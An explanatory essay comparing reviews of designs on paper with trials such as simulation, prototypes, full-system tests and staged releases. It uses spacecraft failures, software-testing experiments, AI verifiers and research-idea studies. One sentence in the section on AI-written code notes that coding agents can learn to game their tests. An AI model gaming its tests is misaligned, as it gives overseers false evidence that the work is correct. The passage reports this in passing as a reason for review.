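# Prototypes, simulation and staged rollout as complements to reviewing designs on paper

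## What reading a design can show and what running it can show

Engineers, software teams and governments have two broad ways of checking a design or plan before they commit to it. In a design review, qualified people (or, lately, AI models) examine drawings, analyses, code or plans without running what they describe. In a trial, people carry out part of the design, simulate it, or carry out the whole of it on a limited scale. Computer simulations, prototypes, test flights, pilot schemes and staged software releases are all trials. Reviews and trials miss different errors, and few projects can do as much of either as they would like, so it matters which errors need a trial and what sort of trial would expose them.

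### The Genesis capsule

NASA launched the Genesis spacecraft in August 2001 to collect solar wind particles. Its return capsule reached Earth on 8 September 2004. It was supposed to glide down under a parafoil over the Utah desert, where helicopters were waiting to hook it out of the air. No parachute opened, and the capsule hit the ground at 193 miles per hour (311 km/h).

NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report* traced the crash to the capsule's deceleration switches. Each switch held a small mass on a spring. As the atmosphere slowed the capsule, the mass should have compressed the spring, closed a circuit and started the timer for the parachute charges. The switches were upside down, so the springs could not compress. The error was in the drawing, which the technicians had followed exactly.

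Genesis inherited its electronics from Stardust, an earlier sample-return mission, but needed more circuitry than Stardust's box could hold. Engineers at the contractor, Lockheed Martin, spread the design over six cards in two boxes, stood the cards on edge and moved the switches to a different card. The Stardust schematic they worked from had no warning that the switches were sensitive to direction.

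The project had planned to spin the unit in a centrifuge, which would have shown whether the switches closed under acceleration from the right side. Stardust's unit had passed such a test. But the Genesis unit was four months late on a mission with a capped budget, and the project dropped the centrifuge test and instead compared the Genesis drawings with Stardust's. An electrical engineer with little experience of mechanical drawings made the comparison and concluded that the orientation was correct. The same engineer helped devise a "quick-lift" test, in which someone raised the unit sharply by hand to see whether the switches made contact. This test checked the wiring but not the direction, and managers thought it replaced the centrifuge test. *Genesis* (Ellis, 2013) quotes Michael Ryschkewitsch, who chaired the investigation, as describing "confusion around what testing needed to be done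 and what the tests meant".

The Genesis board held that a correct comparison with Stardust on paper would have revealed the inversion. It accepted drawing inspection as a legitimate method, though less desirable than a direct test. The centrifuge test was easier for the person doing the checking, because noticing that a switch has stayed open doesn't require reading a mechanical drawing.

### What review catches and what escapes it

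Review costs little and can happen before anyone has cut metal or written to a live database. Under NASA's systems engineering rules, *NPR 7123.1D*, the purposes of technical reviews include finding weaknesses in a design and judging whether the work is ready for its next stage. Reviewers are best at catching errors that somebody has made before. They can also reason about events that a test programme is unlikely to reproduce. For example, the computer of the Clementine spacecraft, launched in 1994, froze just after commanding a thruster to fire. The program meant to stop excessive firing could not run, and the fuel ran out. Engineers on NEAR, a later asteroid mission, therefore built the cut-off into hardware. NEAR's computer crashed in flight and its thrusters fired thousands of times, but the hardware timer stopped each firing immediately.

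A defect that passes a check which should have caught it is an escape. How often reviews let one through is a matter for programme records, but the reasons recur, and spaceflight supplies an example of each:

- Parts interact. On the WIRE telescope in 1999 a single chip controlled both the "arm" and the "fire" commands for the explosive charges, and when it briefly switched on all its outputs at power-up, the telescope's cover came off and the coolant escaped.
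- Designers assume the wrong environment. The first Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, carried guidance software from Ariane 4, but its horizontal speed built up five times faster than Ariane 4's, and the resulting value was too large for the software, which shut down.
- Size and load change behaviour. A Pegasus XL, a lengthened version of an existing rocket, lost control in 1994 under aerodynamic loads its designers had not expected.
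- People do something reasonable that the designer did not intend. Technicians told to put tape "within 0.5 inches" of a flange wrapped it as tightly as they could, unaware that the connector underneath had to pull apart in flight, and in 1999 two rocket stages failed to separate.
- Time passes. Oxidiser probably seeped through valves on Mars Observer during its eleven-month cruise and met the fuel when the spacecraft pressurised its tanks.

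These are execution-only failures, meaning that reviewers did not find them on paper and they appeared when someone built the design or carried out the plan. The term includes failures that perfect reviewers could have found but actual reviewers missed, so it covers Genesis too. Several of the facts behind these losses had already been published. For example, the manufacturer of the WIRE chip had described its start-up behaviour in application notes that the designers did not take into account. A trial can reveal such a fact even if no one thought to look it up.

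*Lost in Translation* (Young and Novack, 2017) collects nine cases in which space engineers had a sign, polarity or orientation backwards. Tests caught three of the errors before flight, including a reversed steering command on the Apollo lunar module. The other six reached flight, and three of those, including Genesis, ended in the loss of the vehicle. The cases show that tests of assembled systems have caught errors of this type that earlier checks missed. They can't be used to rank testing against design review, because the list is not a representative sample and leaves out every reversed sign that a reviewer corrected on a drawing.

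Young and Novack also offer a simple model of how much a second check reduces risk. If the chance of a fatal error is 1 in 1,000, and an integrated test misses such an error 1 time in 100, the remaining risk is 1 in 100,000. This calculation holds only if the checks fail independently. If people do each check less thoroughly because they are relying on the other, two checks can be less effective than one. On Genesis, the checks probably were not independent. According to the slides at the electronics design review, the project would run a centrifuge test, and NASA's board thought reviewers might have examined the switches less closely for that reason. The project then cancelled the test, partly because some managers may have believed that the drawing inspection had settled the matter.

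### The ladder of trials

Trials range from cheap and artificial to expensive and real. The times below are rough and vary a good deal between fields.

| Rung | What runs | Wait for a result | Cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A computer model of the design and its surroundings | Seconds to days | Computing time |
| Component test | One part on a bench | Hours to weeks | Usually the part |
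| Engineering model | A working unit, built to the design before the flight or production unit | Weeks to months | A unit nobody depends on |
| Full-scale test | The whole system at real size, in or near real conditions | Months to years | Expensive hardware, sometimes lives |
| Limited release | The real product, with a few users or at a few sites | Hours to years | Harm to a small group |
| Full use | The real product, everywhere | Up to the whole service life | Harm to everyone exposed |

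How much a trial can show depends partly on its fidelity, which is how closely the test article and its surroundings match those of real use. NASA's systems engineering glossary grades test articles by fidelity. A "breadboard" shows only that the function works, often with off-the-shelf parts. A "brassboard" uses as much of the operational hardware as possible and runs in simulated conditions. An "engineering unit" resembles the final product as closely as possible. NASA also distinguishes a laboratory environment, which is not meant to imitate real use, from a "relevant environment", which is the part of the operational environment needed to demonstrate the risky aspects of the design, and from the operational environment itself.

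That middle category shows that a test has to match real conditions closely where the risk lies, but can match them poorly elsewhere. A centrifuge resembles a fall through the atmosphere in almost nothing except the size and direction of the acceleration, but the Genesis switches responded to those. Late in the project, a launch delay gave the team time for more tests of the whole system. These were closer to the real mission in most respects, but they could not have found the fault because the set-up bypassed the switches.

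The faster a team gets feedback, the more mistakes it can find and correct. An engineer who finds a mistake in a simulation tonight can run it again tomorrow. But the Genesis team got its first real evidence about the spacecraft's switches three years after launch. By then Stardust was also in space with a related parachute system, and its team could not change the hardware. Ellis reports that they rehearsed emergencies instead, and Stardust landed safely in January 2006.

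The third property is whether harm can be undone. Two Earth-observing satellites in Young and Novack's list, TOMS-EP and TIMED, reached orbit with the polarity of their magnetic steering reversed, and engineers corrected both from the ground with new software. Genesis had a similar error in a part that had to work once, within seconds, and could not be repaired.

More realistic ways of checking a design are usually slower and harder to reverse, which is the reason to start with less realistic ones. Software is a partial exception, since a company can release a new version to a few real users, watch it for an hour and withdraw it.

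### What a run of successes proves

A single centrifuge trial would have exposed the problem on Genesis, because a switch mounted upside down fails every time. Trials are much worse at revealing failures that happen only occasionally. If a design has a 1% chance of failing on each use, a team that runs a hundred independent trials still has a 37% chance of seeing no failure.

Statisticians have a shortcut for judging a clean record, the rule of three. Suppose a design has survived n independent trials without a failure, and let p be its true failure rate. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the largest p that remains plausible, set that chance at 5%:

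(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the upper 95% confidence bound, because at any higher failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%. Three hundred trials without a failure are therefore still compatible with a failure rate of 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons, some of whom were claiming complication rates of zero, and they recommend the approximation for n above 30. It is poor for short runs. For ten trials it gives 30%, where the exact figure is 26%.

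*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) works through a medical case. An established contrast agent for X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, or 0.15%. A new agent has been given to 167 patients with no serious reactions. The rule of three puts the upper bound on its risk at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk, so this record cannot show that the new agent is even as safe as the old one. Lowering the bound to 0.15% would take 2,000 patients with no reaction.

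The arithmetic also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises reviewers who read a report of zero harms to check how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The trials counted in n must also be independent. In *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, children received the varnish several times and none reacted. If a child who tolerates the first application will tolerate all the others, the repeats add no information, and n is the number of children. With no reactions in the data, the researchers could not tell how far this was true, and they calculated the bound under three assumptions.

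Winkler and colleagues object that the rule leaves out what people already know. Someone who expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old, and is 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%, can combine that belief with the 167 clean cases to get a bound of 0.11% instead of 1.8%. Prior knowledge does count, but almost all of the gain comes from assuming that the new thing resembles the old one, and the Genesis team had made the same assumption about Stardust. The cruder bound is safer to use when a design has changed in ways nobody has fully traced.

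### Designs and plans from AI models

AI models now produce designs, code and plans faster than people can review them. Adding reviewers helps only up to a point, because some plans are much easier to propose than to judge. A model can draft a ten-year scheme for reorganising a hospital system in a minute, and a panel of experts may study it for a month without agreeing on whether it would work. The reviewers may also know less about the subject than the model does, much like an electrical engineer checking a mechanical drawing. A trial helps with part of this problem, because people can often recognise a failure that they could not have predicted from the page. But it helps only if the plan's failures appear soon enough to be seen and are small enough to survive.

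## Controlled experiments that compare reviewing with running

Accident reports show that reviewers miss errors, but not whether a trial would have caught more for the same effort. To find out, researchers give the same programs, designs or ideas to people who read them and people who run them, and compare the results. The tasks must be small enough to repeat many times, produce results within days or months, and hurt nobody when they fail, so the evidence comes from short programs, egg containers, web pages and AI research projects. It may not carry over to a dam or a pension reform, whose faults can take decades to appear and may be impossible to undo.

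### Programmers reading and testing the same code

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, asked 74 people to look for faults in four short programs. Forty-two were students at the University of Maryland, and 32 were professionals at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation with an average of ten years' experience. The programs contained 34 known faults, some left by the original programmers and some added for the experiment.

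Each person used three methods, each on a different program. In code reading, they worked out what each piece of the program did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification without running anything. In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification, including values at the edges of the allowed range, and looked for wrong output. In structural testing, they used the source code to choose inputs that would execute every statement, and only then checked the output against the specification.

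Among the professionals, code readers found 1.24 more faults per program than testers did (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.75), and 1.49 more per hour, even though the code had no comments and the professionals were more used to functional testing. In one class of students, readers and functional testers did equally well, and structural testers found about one fault fewer per program. In the other class, results did not differ between the three methods.

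The methods also found different kinds of fault:

| Kind of fault | Example | Who found more |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | A module passes the wrong argument to another | Readers |
| Control | A wrong condition sends the program down the wrong path | Functional testers |
| Initialisation | A variable starts with the wrong value | Readers and functional testers |
| Computation | A formula uses the wrong operator | Readers did better than structural testers; functional testers did not clearly differ from either |
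| Data | The program looks for the end of a list in the wrong place | No clear difference |

The readers did surprisingly well at finding interface faults, given that interactions between parts are a common reason faults go undetected in spacecraft. But these programs were short enough for a reader to keep both sides of an interface in mind, and all the relevant facts were on the page. On the WIRE telescope, by contrast, the crucial fact about the chip was in the manufacturer's application notes.

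Testers who ran the programs reported only 70% of the faults that were visible in their own output. The professionals also estimated what share of the faults they had found. Readers' estimates correlated fairly well with their actual performance (0.79), but functional testers' estimates had no detectable relationship to theirs. The functional testers' estimates would therefore have been little help to a team trying to judge how many faults had been missed.

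Replications did not confirm that reading is better in general. Kamsties and Lott (1995) repeated the comparison with students and found the three methods about equally effective, with functional testing the quickest. Wood, Roper and colleagues (1997) found that the best method depended on the program and its faults, and that people using different methods together caught considerably more faults than people all using the same one.

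### AI models reading and testing the same code

Software engineers now face the same choice with AI-written code. A coding agent (an AI model that can edit files and run commands) can produce dozens of candidate fixes for one bug, and a program or model called a verifier has to pick the best. Some verifiers run tests on each fix, and others only read it.

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared reviewing with running on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with hidden tests that decide whether a fix works. The agent solved 34.4% of the problems with a single attempt. With 26 attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 64.4% of the problems, which is the highest score possible for a verifier that picks one of those attempts. A verifier that ran model-written tests levelled off at about 42–43%, and so did one that read the agent's work and estimated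 whether it was correct. Combining the two verifiers raised the score to 51%.

Combining the verifiers helped because they made different mistakes. The tests often gave good and bad fixes the same score. The reading model's scores distinguished between candidates but were influenced by style and by the agent's own account of its reasoning. Young and Novack's calculation for spacecraft depends on checks failing independently. These two checks were at least independent enough for each to catch some of the other's errors.

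In a later experiment, reading candidate bug fixes was a better way to choose between them than running tests. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had a model explore the code around each bug and write a checklist of what a good fix should do. A second model then scored 16 candidate fixes against the checklist without running them. With fixes from one coding model, choosing at random solved 39.6% of the problems, and choosing a correct fix whenever there was one would have solved 65.6%. Choosing with model-written tests solved 49.0% and choosing with the checklists solved 54.2%, which is 36% and 56% of the possible improvement over random choice.

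This shows that careful reading can identify correct fixes more reliably than a poor set of tests. It doesn't show that reading code is better than running it, because the hidden tests that decided which fixes were correct also ran the code. Model-written tests help only if they run and can distinguish a correct fix from a nearly correct one.

Even the hidden tests had gaps. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at fixes that passed those tests but scored badly on the checklist. A model used as a judge rated 54% of the checklist's objections useful, and these most often concerned a missed root cause or an unusual case that the fix did not handle. It rated the other 46% unhelpful, for example because the checklist required one particular way of fixing the bug. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes test feedback used in training as noisy and sparse, and adds scores from a model that reads the code. Agents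 can also learn to game their tests, which is another reason to review the result.

### Prototypes and product ideas

Software under review already exists and can be run in seconds, but designers have to decide whether to spend scarce time on a prototype. *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints* (Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer, 2009) reports an experiment in which 28 people designed a container to protect a raw egg in a fall. Half could test their designs repeatedly as they worked. The others had the same amount of time but could not test until the end. The first group's containers survived higher drops, and people in that group who had never tried the task did as well as experienced people who could not test until the end.

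The timing of feedback also matters. In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010) had 33 people design a web advertisement for a magazine. Everyone made the same number of prototypes and received the same amount of criticism, but some received it after each prototype and others only after making several. The final advertisements from those who made several first got more clicks and higher ratings from experts. People who got feedback on one design at a time tended to keep refining that design, while those who got it on several at once could compare them.

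Web companies test ideas on a much larger scale. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns some users to a new version of a page and keeps the others on the old one as a control group, as in a canary release. By the time an idea is tested this way, a team has already considered it good enough to build. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) reported that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) added that about a third made no difference and a third made things worse, and that only 10–20% of experiments at Google and at Microsoft's search engine Bing gave positive results.

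These figures measure how well people forecast an idea's effect more than how well they find defects. A new page layout that changes nothing has not failed in the way the Genesis parachute did, and a mature product is hard to improve. But the tests also showed that people had undervalued some good ideas. An employee at Bing suggested a small change to how the site displayed advertisement headlines, and managers gave it low priority for more than six months. When an engineer finally tried it, revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. A review that wrongly rejects an idea usually leaves no evidence of the mistake, because nobody builds the rejected idea.

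### Research ideas before and after execution

Research ideas are closer to the plans that AI models now write, because they take weeks to carry out and experts judge them on paper first. A team at Stanford asked researchers in natural language processing to rate ideas written by other researchers and by an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel, without knowing which ideas were the AI's. Si, Hashimoto and Yang then had people carry out a sample of those ideas for *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025).

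The experienced researchers recruited for the study each chose a topic and were randomly assigned an idea from it, without being told the idea's source. They could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method. Of the 43 who finished, 19 worked on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. They spent an average of 103 hours each and submitted their code and a four-page paper. A panel of 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

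The average scores, out of ten, were:

| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, executed | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. Some of the drop may come from different reviewers or a stricter standard for finished papers than for proposals, but the human ideas went through the same changes and mostly kept their scores.

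It is less certain that the human ideas ended up better. They scored higher on all four measures, but with only 43 projects the differences were not statistically significant. Most of the differences became significant when Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews separately, but this treats several opinions of one project as independent evidence.

Scores before execution mostly correlated only weakly with scores afterwards, which is a more troubling result for anyone choosing projects on paper. Among the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, meaning that ideas that looked more exciting tended to produce less exciting results.

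The reviewers' comments help to explain this. When reviewing proposals, many gave an idea credit on the assumption that it would work. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that if the method proved ineffective there might be no paper. After execution, reviewers could see that a method had barely beaten a simple prompt, or that it needed a lot of computing. They also noticed flaws, such as missing comparisons with existing methods, that a careful reader could have found in the proposal but that the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

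Carrying out an idea can also change it. One AI proposal planned to have native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, which a reviewer had called a possible major contribution. The person carrying it out replaced the human raters with an AI model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. This happened to six AI ideas and no human ideas. Removing all six from the analysis did not change the conclusions. The AI had been worse than the humans at proposing work that was feasible in three months. That is a defect in a plan, but a different one from proposing a method that doesn't work.

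All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, a topic chosen because people could test such ideas quickly and cheaply. Newer models may also write better proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research published in 2026 with more than 90,000 proposals that six current models wrote from the literature up to 2025. In blinded reviews, experts rated the AI proposals below the published work, and the gap was widest on expected success. These experts seem to have recognised on paper a weakness that the Stanford reviewers missed. But the human ideas had already led to publishable papers, whereas nobody had carried out the AI proposals to weed out those that failed.

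### Predicting which idea will work

Picking the better of two ideas might be easier than scoring each one, as the Stanford reviewers had to do. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers that had measured how well each performed. They asked 25 experts to pick the winners from descriptions alone. On ideas in natural language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained for the task, with access to related papers, got 64.4%. On the full test set of 1,585 pairs, the trained model reached 77%, while standard models did no better than chance.

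The trained model had learned from about 6,000 other pairs with known results. So reviewing on paper can improve a good deal if the reviewer has seen enough similar trials. This helps less with a plan unlike anything people have tried before.

How strict a reviewer is also matters. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with the judgments of experts who read the same proposals. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, identified only 5.4% of the proposals that the experts thought unsound and approved every sound one. With a more aggressive prompt, it identified 55.6% of the unsound proposals but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. The change reduced one kind of error but increased the other, and no level of strictness would make up for a reviewer's inability to tell sound proposals from unsound ones.

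### Judging AI safety proposals

Some research has no measured result to predict. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied proposals for AI safety research, which often concerns the risks of systems that do not exist yet. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each proposal separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

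At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore built the benchmark from clear cases, in which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that another researcher would agree with the preference 77% of the time. The estimate is 83% for pairs in which a single other researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 of those.

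The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. With so few pairs, each result is uncertain by around ten percentage points, so most models were indistinguishable from chance. More computation helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. Doing well on general tests of AI agents did not ensure that a model could predict these researchers' preferences. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on those tests but scored near chance here.

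Part of the problem was that the models gave too much weight to the question each proposal was supposed to answer, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it did much worse than chance on the other 18. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed the models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points. Such biases may be fairly easy to correct.

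A higher score is harder to interpret. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score fifteen proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. More importantly, nobody carried out any of the proposals. The benchmark measures whether models agree with experts, and the Stanford evidence suggests that experts' opinions of a proposal can be poor predictors of its results. If a model's score differs from the experts' score, the model could be wrong, or its score could reflect something they missed.

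Running the projects would settle some of these disagreements. In the recorded discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would still work in new situations. An experiment could answer many of those questions, at least for present-day models. Another 21% came from researchers weighting importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which no experiment would resolve. In 17% of cases, one of the researchers had misread the proposal.

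Where a safety problem does have a measurable result, models can skip much of this judging by trying an idea and checking its score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known failures in AI models, such as deception and flattery, and tested the methods on public benchmarks. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

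The *TASTE* proposals would take much more time and money to try. They were modelled on human-written proposals for four-month projects, each with one or two researchers and up to $15,000 of computing a month. If the AI's proposals are of similar size, carrying out the 50 in the benchmark would take 17 to 33 years of researchers' time and up to $3 million of computing.

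## Programme records of defects that passed review

For projects as large as a satellite, most of the evidence comes from failure records, because nobody builds the same satellite twice to compare thorough reviews with thorough tests. Engineers log a defect when they find it, then work out which earlier checks missed it. These records cover real designs and experienced reviewers, which few experiments do. But they include only defects that somebody eventually noticed, and the engineers who decide which check should have caught a defect already know what it was.

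### Escapes from satellite design reviews

*Design Review Improvement Recommendations* (Covington, Hogan and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of 170 cases by the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space programmes, and five satellite builders. It defines an escape as a design defect found after the critical design review, the last review before production. A defect found in a factory test a month later therefore counted as an escape, because reviewers should have found it first.

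Contractors supplied 49 of the cases and answered 19 questions about each, such as why reviewers had missed the defect and whether tests of an engineering model would have revealed it. The other 121 were anomalies in orbit, from 12 programmes. Only 79 of those were design problems, and the records were less detailed, so most of the study's conclusions rest on the 49. Covington, Hogan and colleagues (2015), in *Design Review Improvements Product Overview*, a set of slides on the same work, give examples of the causes:

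| Cause of the escape | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate design review | 60% | Radio signals interfered with each other inside a unit |
| Inadequate analysis | 30% | A gyroscope failed its life test |
| Inadequate requirements | 6% | No requirement limited leakage between two sets of signals |
| Nobody acted on a reviewer's recommendation | 4% | A circuit that resets a unit at power-up |

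The most common weakness in the reviews was missing expertise, at 72%, followed by lack of time, at 14%. Covington and colleagues describe the 72% in one place as a share of the inadequate reviews and in another as a share of all the escapes. The second description fits the numbers better, because the same breakdown has a category at 2%, and one of the about thirty inadequate reviews would be more than 3%.

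Often the reviewers were competent, but none worked in the relevant specialty. One unit, for example, was mostly digital but contained radio-frequency amplifiers. Its reviewers knew about digital circuits and antennas but not radio-frequency circuit boards, where engineers have to keep signals apart and allow for resonances inside the housing.

A third of the missed defects involved reused hardware, as on Genesis. In these cases, engineers had replaced an obsolete part or put an existing unit to a new use, and reviewers tended to check the change without going back to the original requirements and analysis. Eleven of the 49 cases involved interfaces between units, a kind of fault that Basili and Selby's code readers had found easily in short programs.

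About three-quarters of the defects were in a single unit or a smaller part, such as a circuit board, and reviewers at that level should have caught them. On average, a defect got past two reviews, and a circuit board defect got past three.

Covington and colleagues write that their data do not show that more reviews, or more people in each review, reduce the number of defects that escape. They would prefer to put the right specialists into the detailed reviews of boards and units, which they estimate takes 200 to 600 hours of reviewers' time. That time costs little compared with escaped defects that have cost tens of millions of dollars.

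Their sample, like Young and Novack's list, leaves out every defect that reviewers caught, so their data could not have shown even a large benefit from extra reviews.

### What an engineering model would have caught

In 21 of the 49 cases, the contractor had no fully tested engineering model by the critical design review. The designers thought such a model would have exposed the defect in 19 of those 21. Covington and colleagues therefore recommend fully testing the model before the review. Contractors usually earn an incentive payment for passing the review, and under this proposal part of it would depend on completing the tests.

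The designers' judgment is believable, because tests on later hardware did find these defects. An earlier test of a similar unit would probably have found most of them too. Testing earlier mainly saves time and money in these cases, since engineers can correct an engineering model before anyone has built the flight unit.

But the comparison favours testing, because it sets a complete test programme, imagined by people who knew what it had to find, against reviews that actually took place, with missing specialists and short deadlines. A complete review with the right people might have caught many of the same defects. A real test programme can also omit the one test that would have revealed the defect, as the Genesis team's did.

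The count also seems to imply that in the other 28 cases there was a tested engineering model and the defect escaped anyway. Whether models prevent escapes depends on how common they are among all designs, including the ones that had no escapes. If s is the share of all designs that have a tested model, the escape rate with a model, relative to the rate without one, is:

(28 / s) ÷ (21 / (1 − s))

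If 80% of designs have a model, their escape rate is one-third that of designs without one, and models look very effective. If 40% have one, their escape rate is twice that of designs without one. The 49 cases don't show which percentage is closer to the truth.

### Defects that reach the vacuum chamber

Tests let defects through as well. In a thermal vacuum test, engineers put an assembled satellite in a chamber, pump out the air, and heat and cool the satellite as space would. The test is slow and expensive, and some satellite developers wanted to drop it as budgets tightened in the 1990s. Wright and Arnheim, in *Insight into the Value of System Level Thermal Vacuum Testing*, used the records of 39 US government satellites launched between 1983 and 1997 to work out what developers would lose by dropping the test.

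The count covered "mission degrading failures", meaning hardware faults that would have made the satellite less reliable if it had flown with them. These include the loss of a backup unit, so a satellite could survive many of them. The count excluded operator mistakes and faulty test equipment.

The test found an average of 4.1 such failures per satellite, and at least one on every satellite. Most could have appeared without a vacuum. About 0.8 per satellite clearly depended on the vacuum, for example because a part overheated without air around it, and another 0.9 possibly did. Wright and Arnheim conclude that without the test, between 0.8 and 1.7 failures per satellite would have gone into orbit.

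This range may be too low, because it assumes that other checks would have caught everything else. But 44% of the failures found in the thermal vacuum test were defects that previous tests and inspections had missed, including broken wires, bent connector pins and splashes of solder on circuit boards. About half of these defects dated from before the hardware arrived for assembly into the satellite.

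The thermal vacuum test also missed some failures. Wright and Arnheim put its effectiveness, roughly the share of detectable failures it caught, at 72%, or 66% excluding faults that engineers noticed while preparing the satellite in the chamber. Later work on the ground revealed another 3.4 failures per satellite, 47% of which had escaped earlier checks, including the thermal vacuum test.

Multiplying miss rates, as Young and Novack do, implies that two checks that each caught 70% of defects would let only 9% past both. But the defects that survive the first check are probably harder to find than average, so the second is likely to catch less than 70% of them.

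Twenty-five of the satellites had already been heated and cooled at normal air pressure. These averaged 3.7 failures in the vacuum chamber, compared with 4.8 for the other 14. Wright and Arnheim take this as a sign that the earlier test removes defects.

The satellites that skipped the earlier test may also have had more failures because more of them were the first of their type. Seven of the 39 satellites were the first of their type, and these averaged 6.0 failures, compared with 3.7 for later ones. If all seven were among the 14 that skipped the earlier test, that group would average about 4.8 even if the test had no effect.

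### Test like you fly

Space engineers follow the rule "test like you fly" to make tests more revealing. They set up the hardware and software as for flight, then run the mission's events in order, using the commands operators will send and conditions as close to the real ones as they can create. They also list whatever they cannot reproduce and look for another way to check it. Covington and colleagues expect an engineering model to go through these "day in the life" tests, along with long endurance runs.

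The rule exists because a system can pass when each function is tested separately and still fail when the functions run in sequence or together. A unit may work after a clean start but not after six hours of other tasks, or two units may work separately but draw too much power together. Boeing, for instance, tested the software for its Starliner capsule in segments before the capsule's troubled first flight in 2019. Covington and colleagues also blame unrealistic test conditions for some defects that were found only when the whole spacecraft was tested.

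No ground test reproduces a mission completely. Engineers cannot remove gravity for a week or run a satellite for its full fifteen-year life before launching it. They may install some parts, such as solar arrays, only after the thermal vacuum test. They often don't repeat the environmental tests after a late repair, so the satellite that flies differs slightly from the one they tested.

Realistic tests also tend to come late, when repairs are expensive. A vacuum chamber test is an expensive way to find a bent pin that an inspector could have seen months earlier. Realistic tests are most useful for faults that depend on the mission's conditions or sequence, and a simple early check would catch many of the others.

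### Prototypes and overruns in weapon programmes

If early tests prevent expensive repairs, programmes that build prototypes should have smaller overruns. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has looked for this effect in weapon programmes. In 2002, GAO recommended that the Pentagon require evidence from prototypes before programmes moved on to demonstrating a complete system. The Pentagon changed its policy the following year to add a review of whether the design was ready.

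Two decades later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* for 2023 found that only 5 of 23 major programmes had tested a complete, integrated prototype by their critical design review. The 2026 edition uses a more demanding standard, which few programmes meet. It requires a physical prototype that is tested in operational conditions and linked either to a digital twin (a simulation of that particular system, kept up to date with its data) or to a connected digital record of the design.

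The comparisons of outcomes come from earlier editions. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) covers 21 programmes in this analysis. Those that tested a prototype by the critical design review had schedule growth of 13.3%, and those that did not had 43.2%. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* for 2022 repeats the analysis with 27 programmes. For each of three practices, the table gives the difference between programmes that followed it and programmes that did not, apparently in percentage points, as in 2020:

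| Practice | Unit cost growth | Schedule growth |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a preliminary design review before development starts | 36.4 lower | 31.7 lower |
| Releasing at least 90% of drawings by the critical design review | 49.0 lower | 46.1 lower |
| Testing an integrated prototype by the critical design review | 26.4 lower | 31.4 lower |

The largest differences are associated with finishing the drawings, which involves no testing. A programme with familiar technology and stable requirements can more easily finish its drawings, hold its reviews on time and build an early prototype, but it would probably overrun less even if it did none of these things. A programme already in trouble may hold its critical design review on the planned date even though the prototype is late.

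GAO found links between such practices and better outcomes five years in a row, but this is weaker evidence than five independent findings would be, because each year's analysis relied mostly on the same programmes as the last. It covered 24 programmes in 2021 and only three more in 2022.

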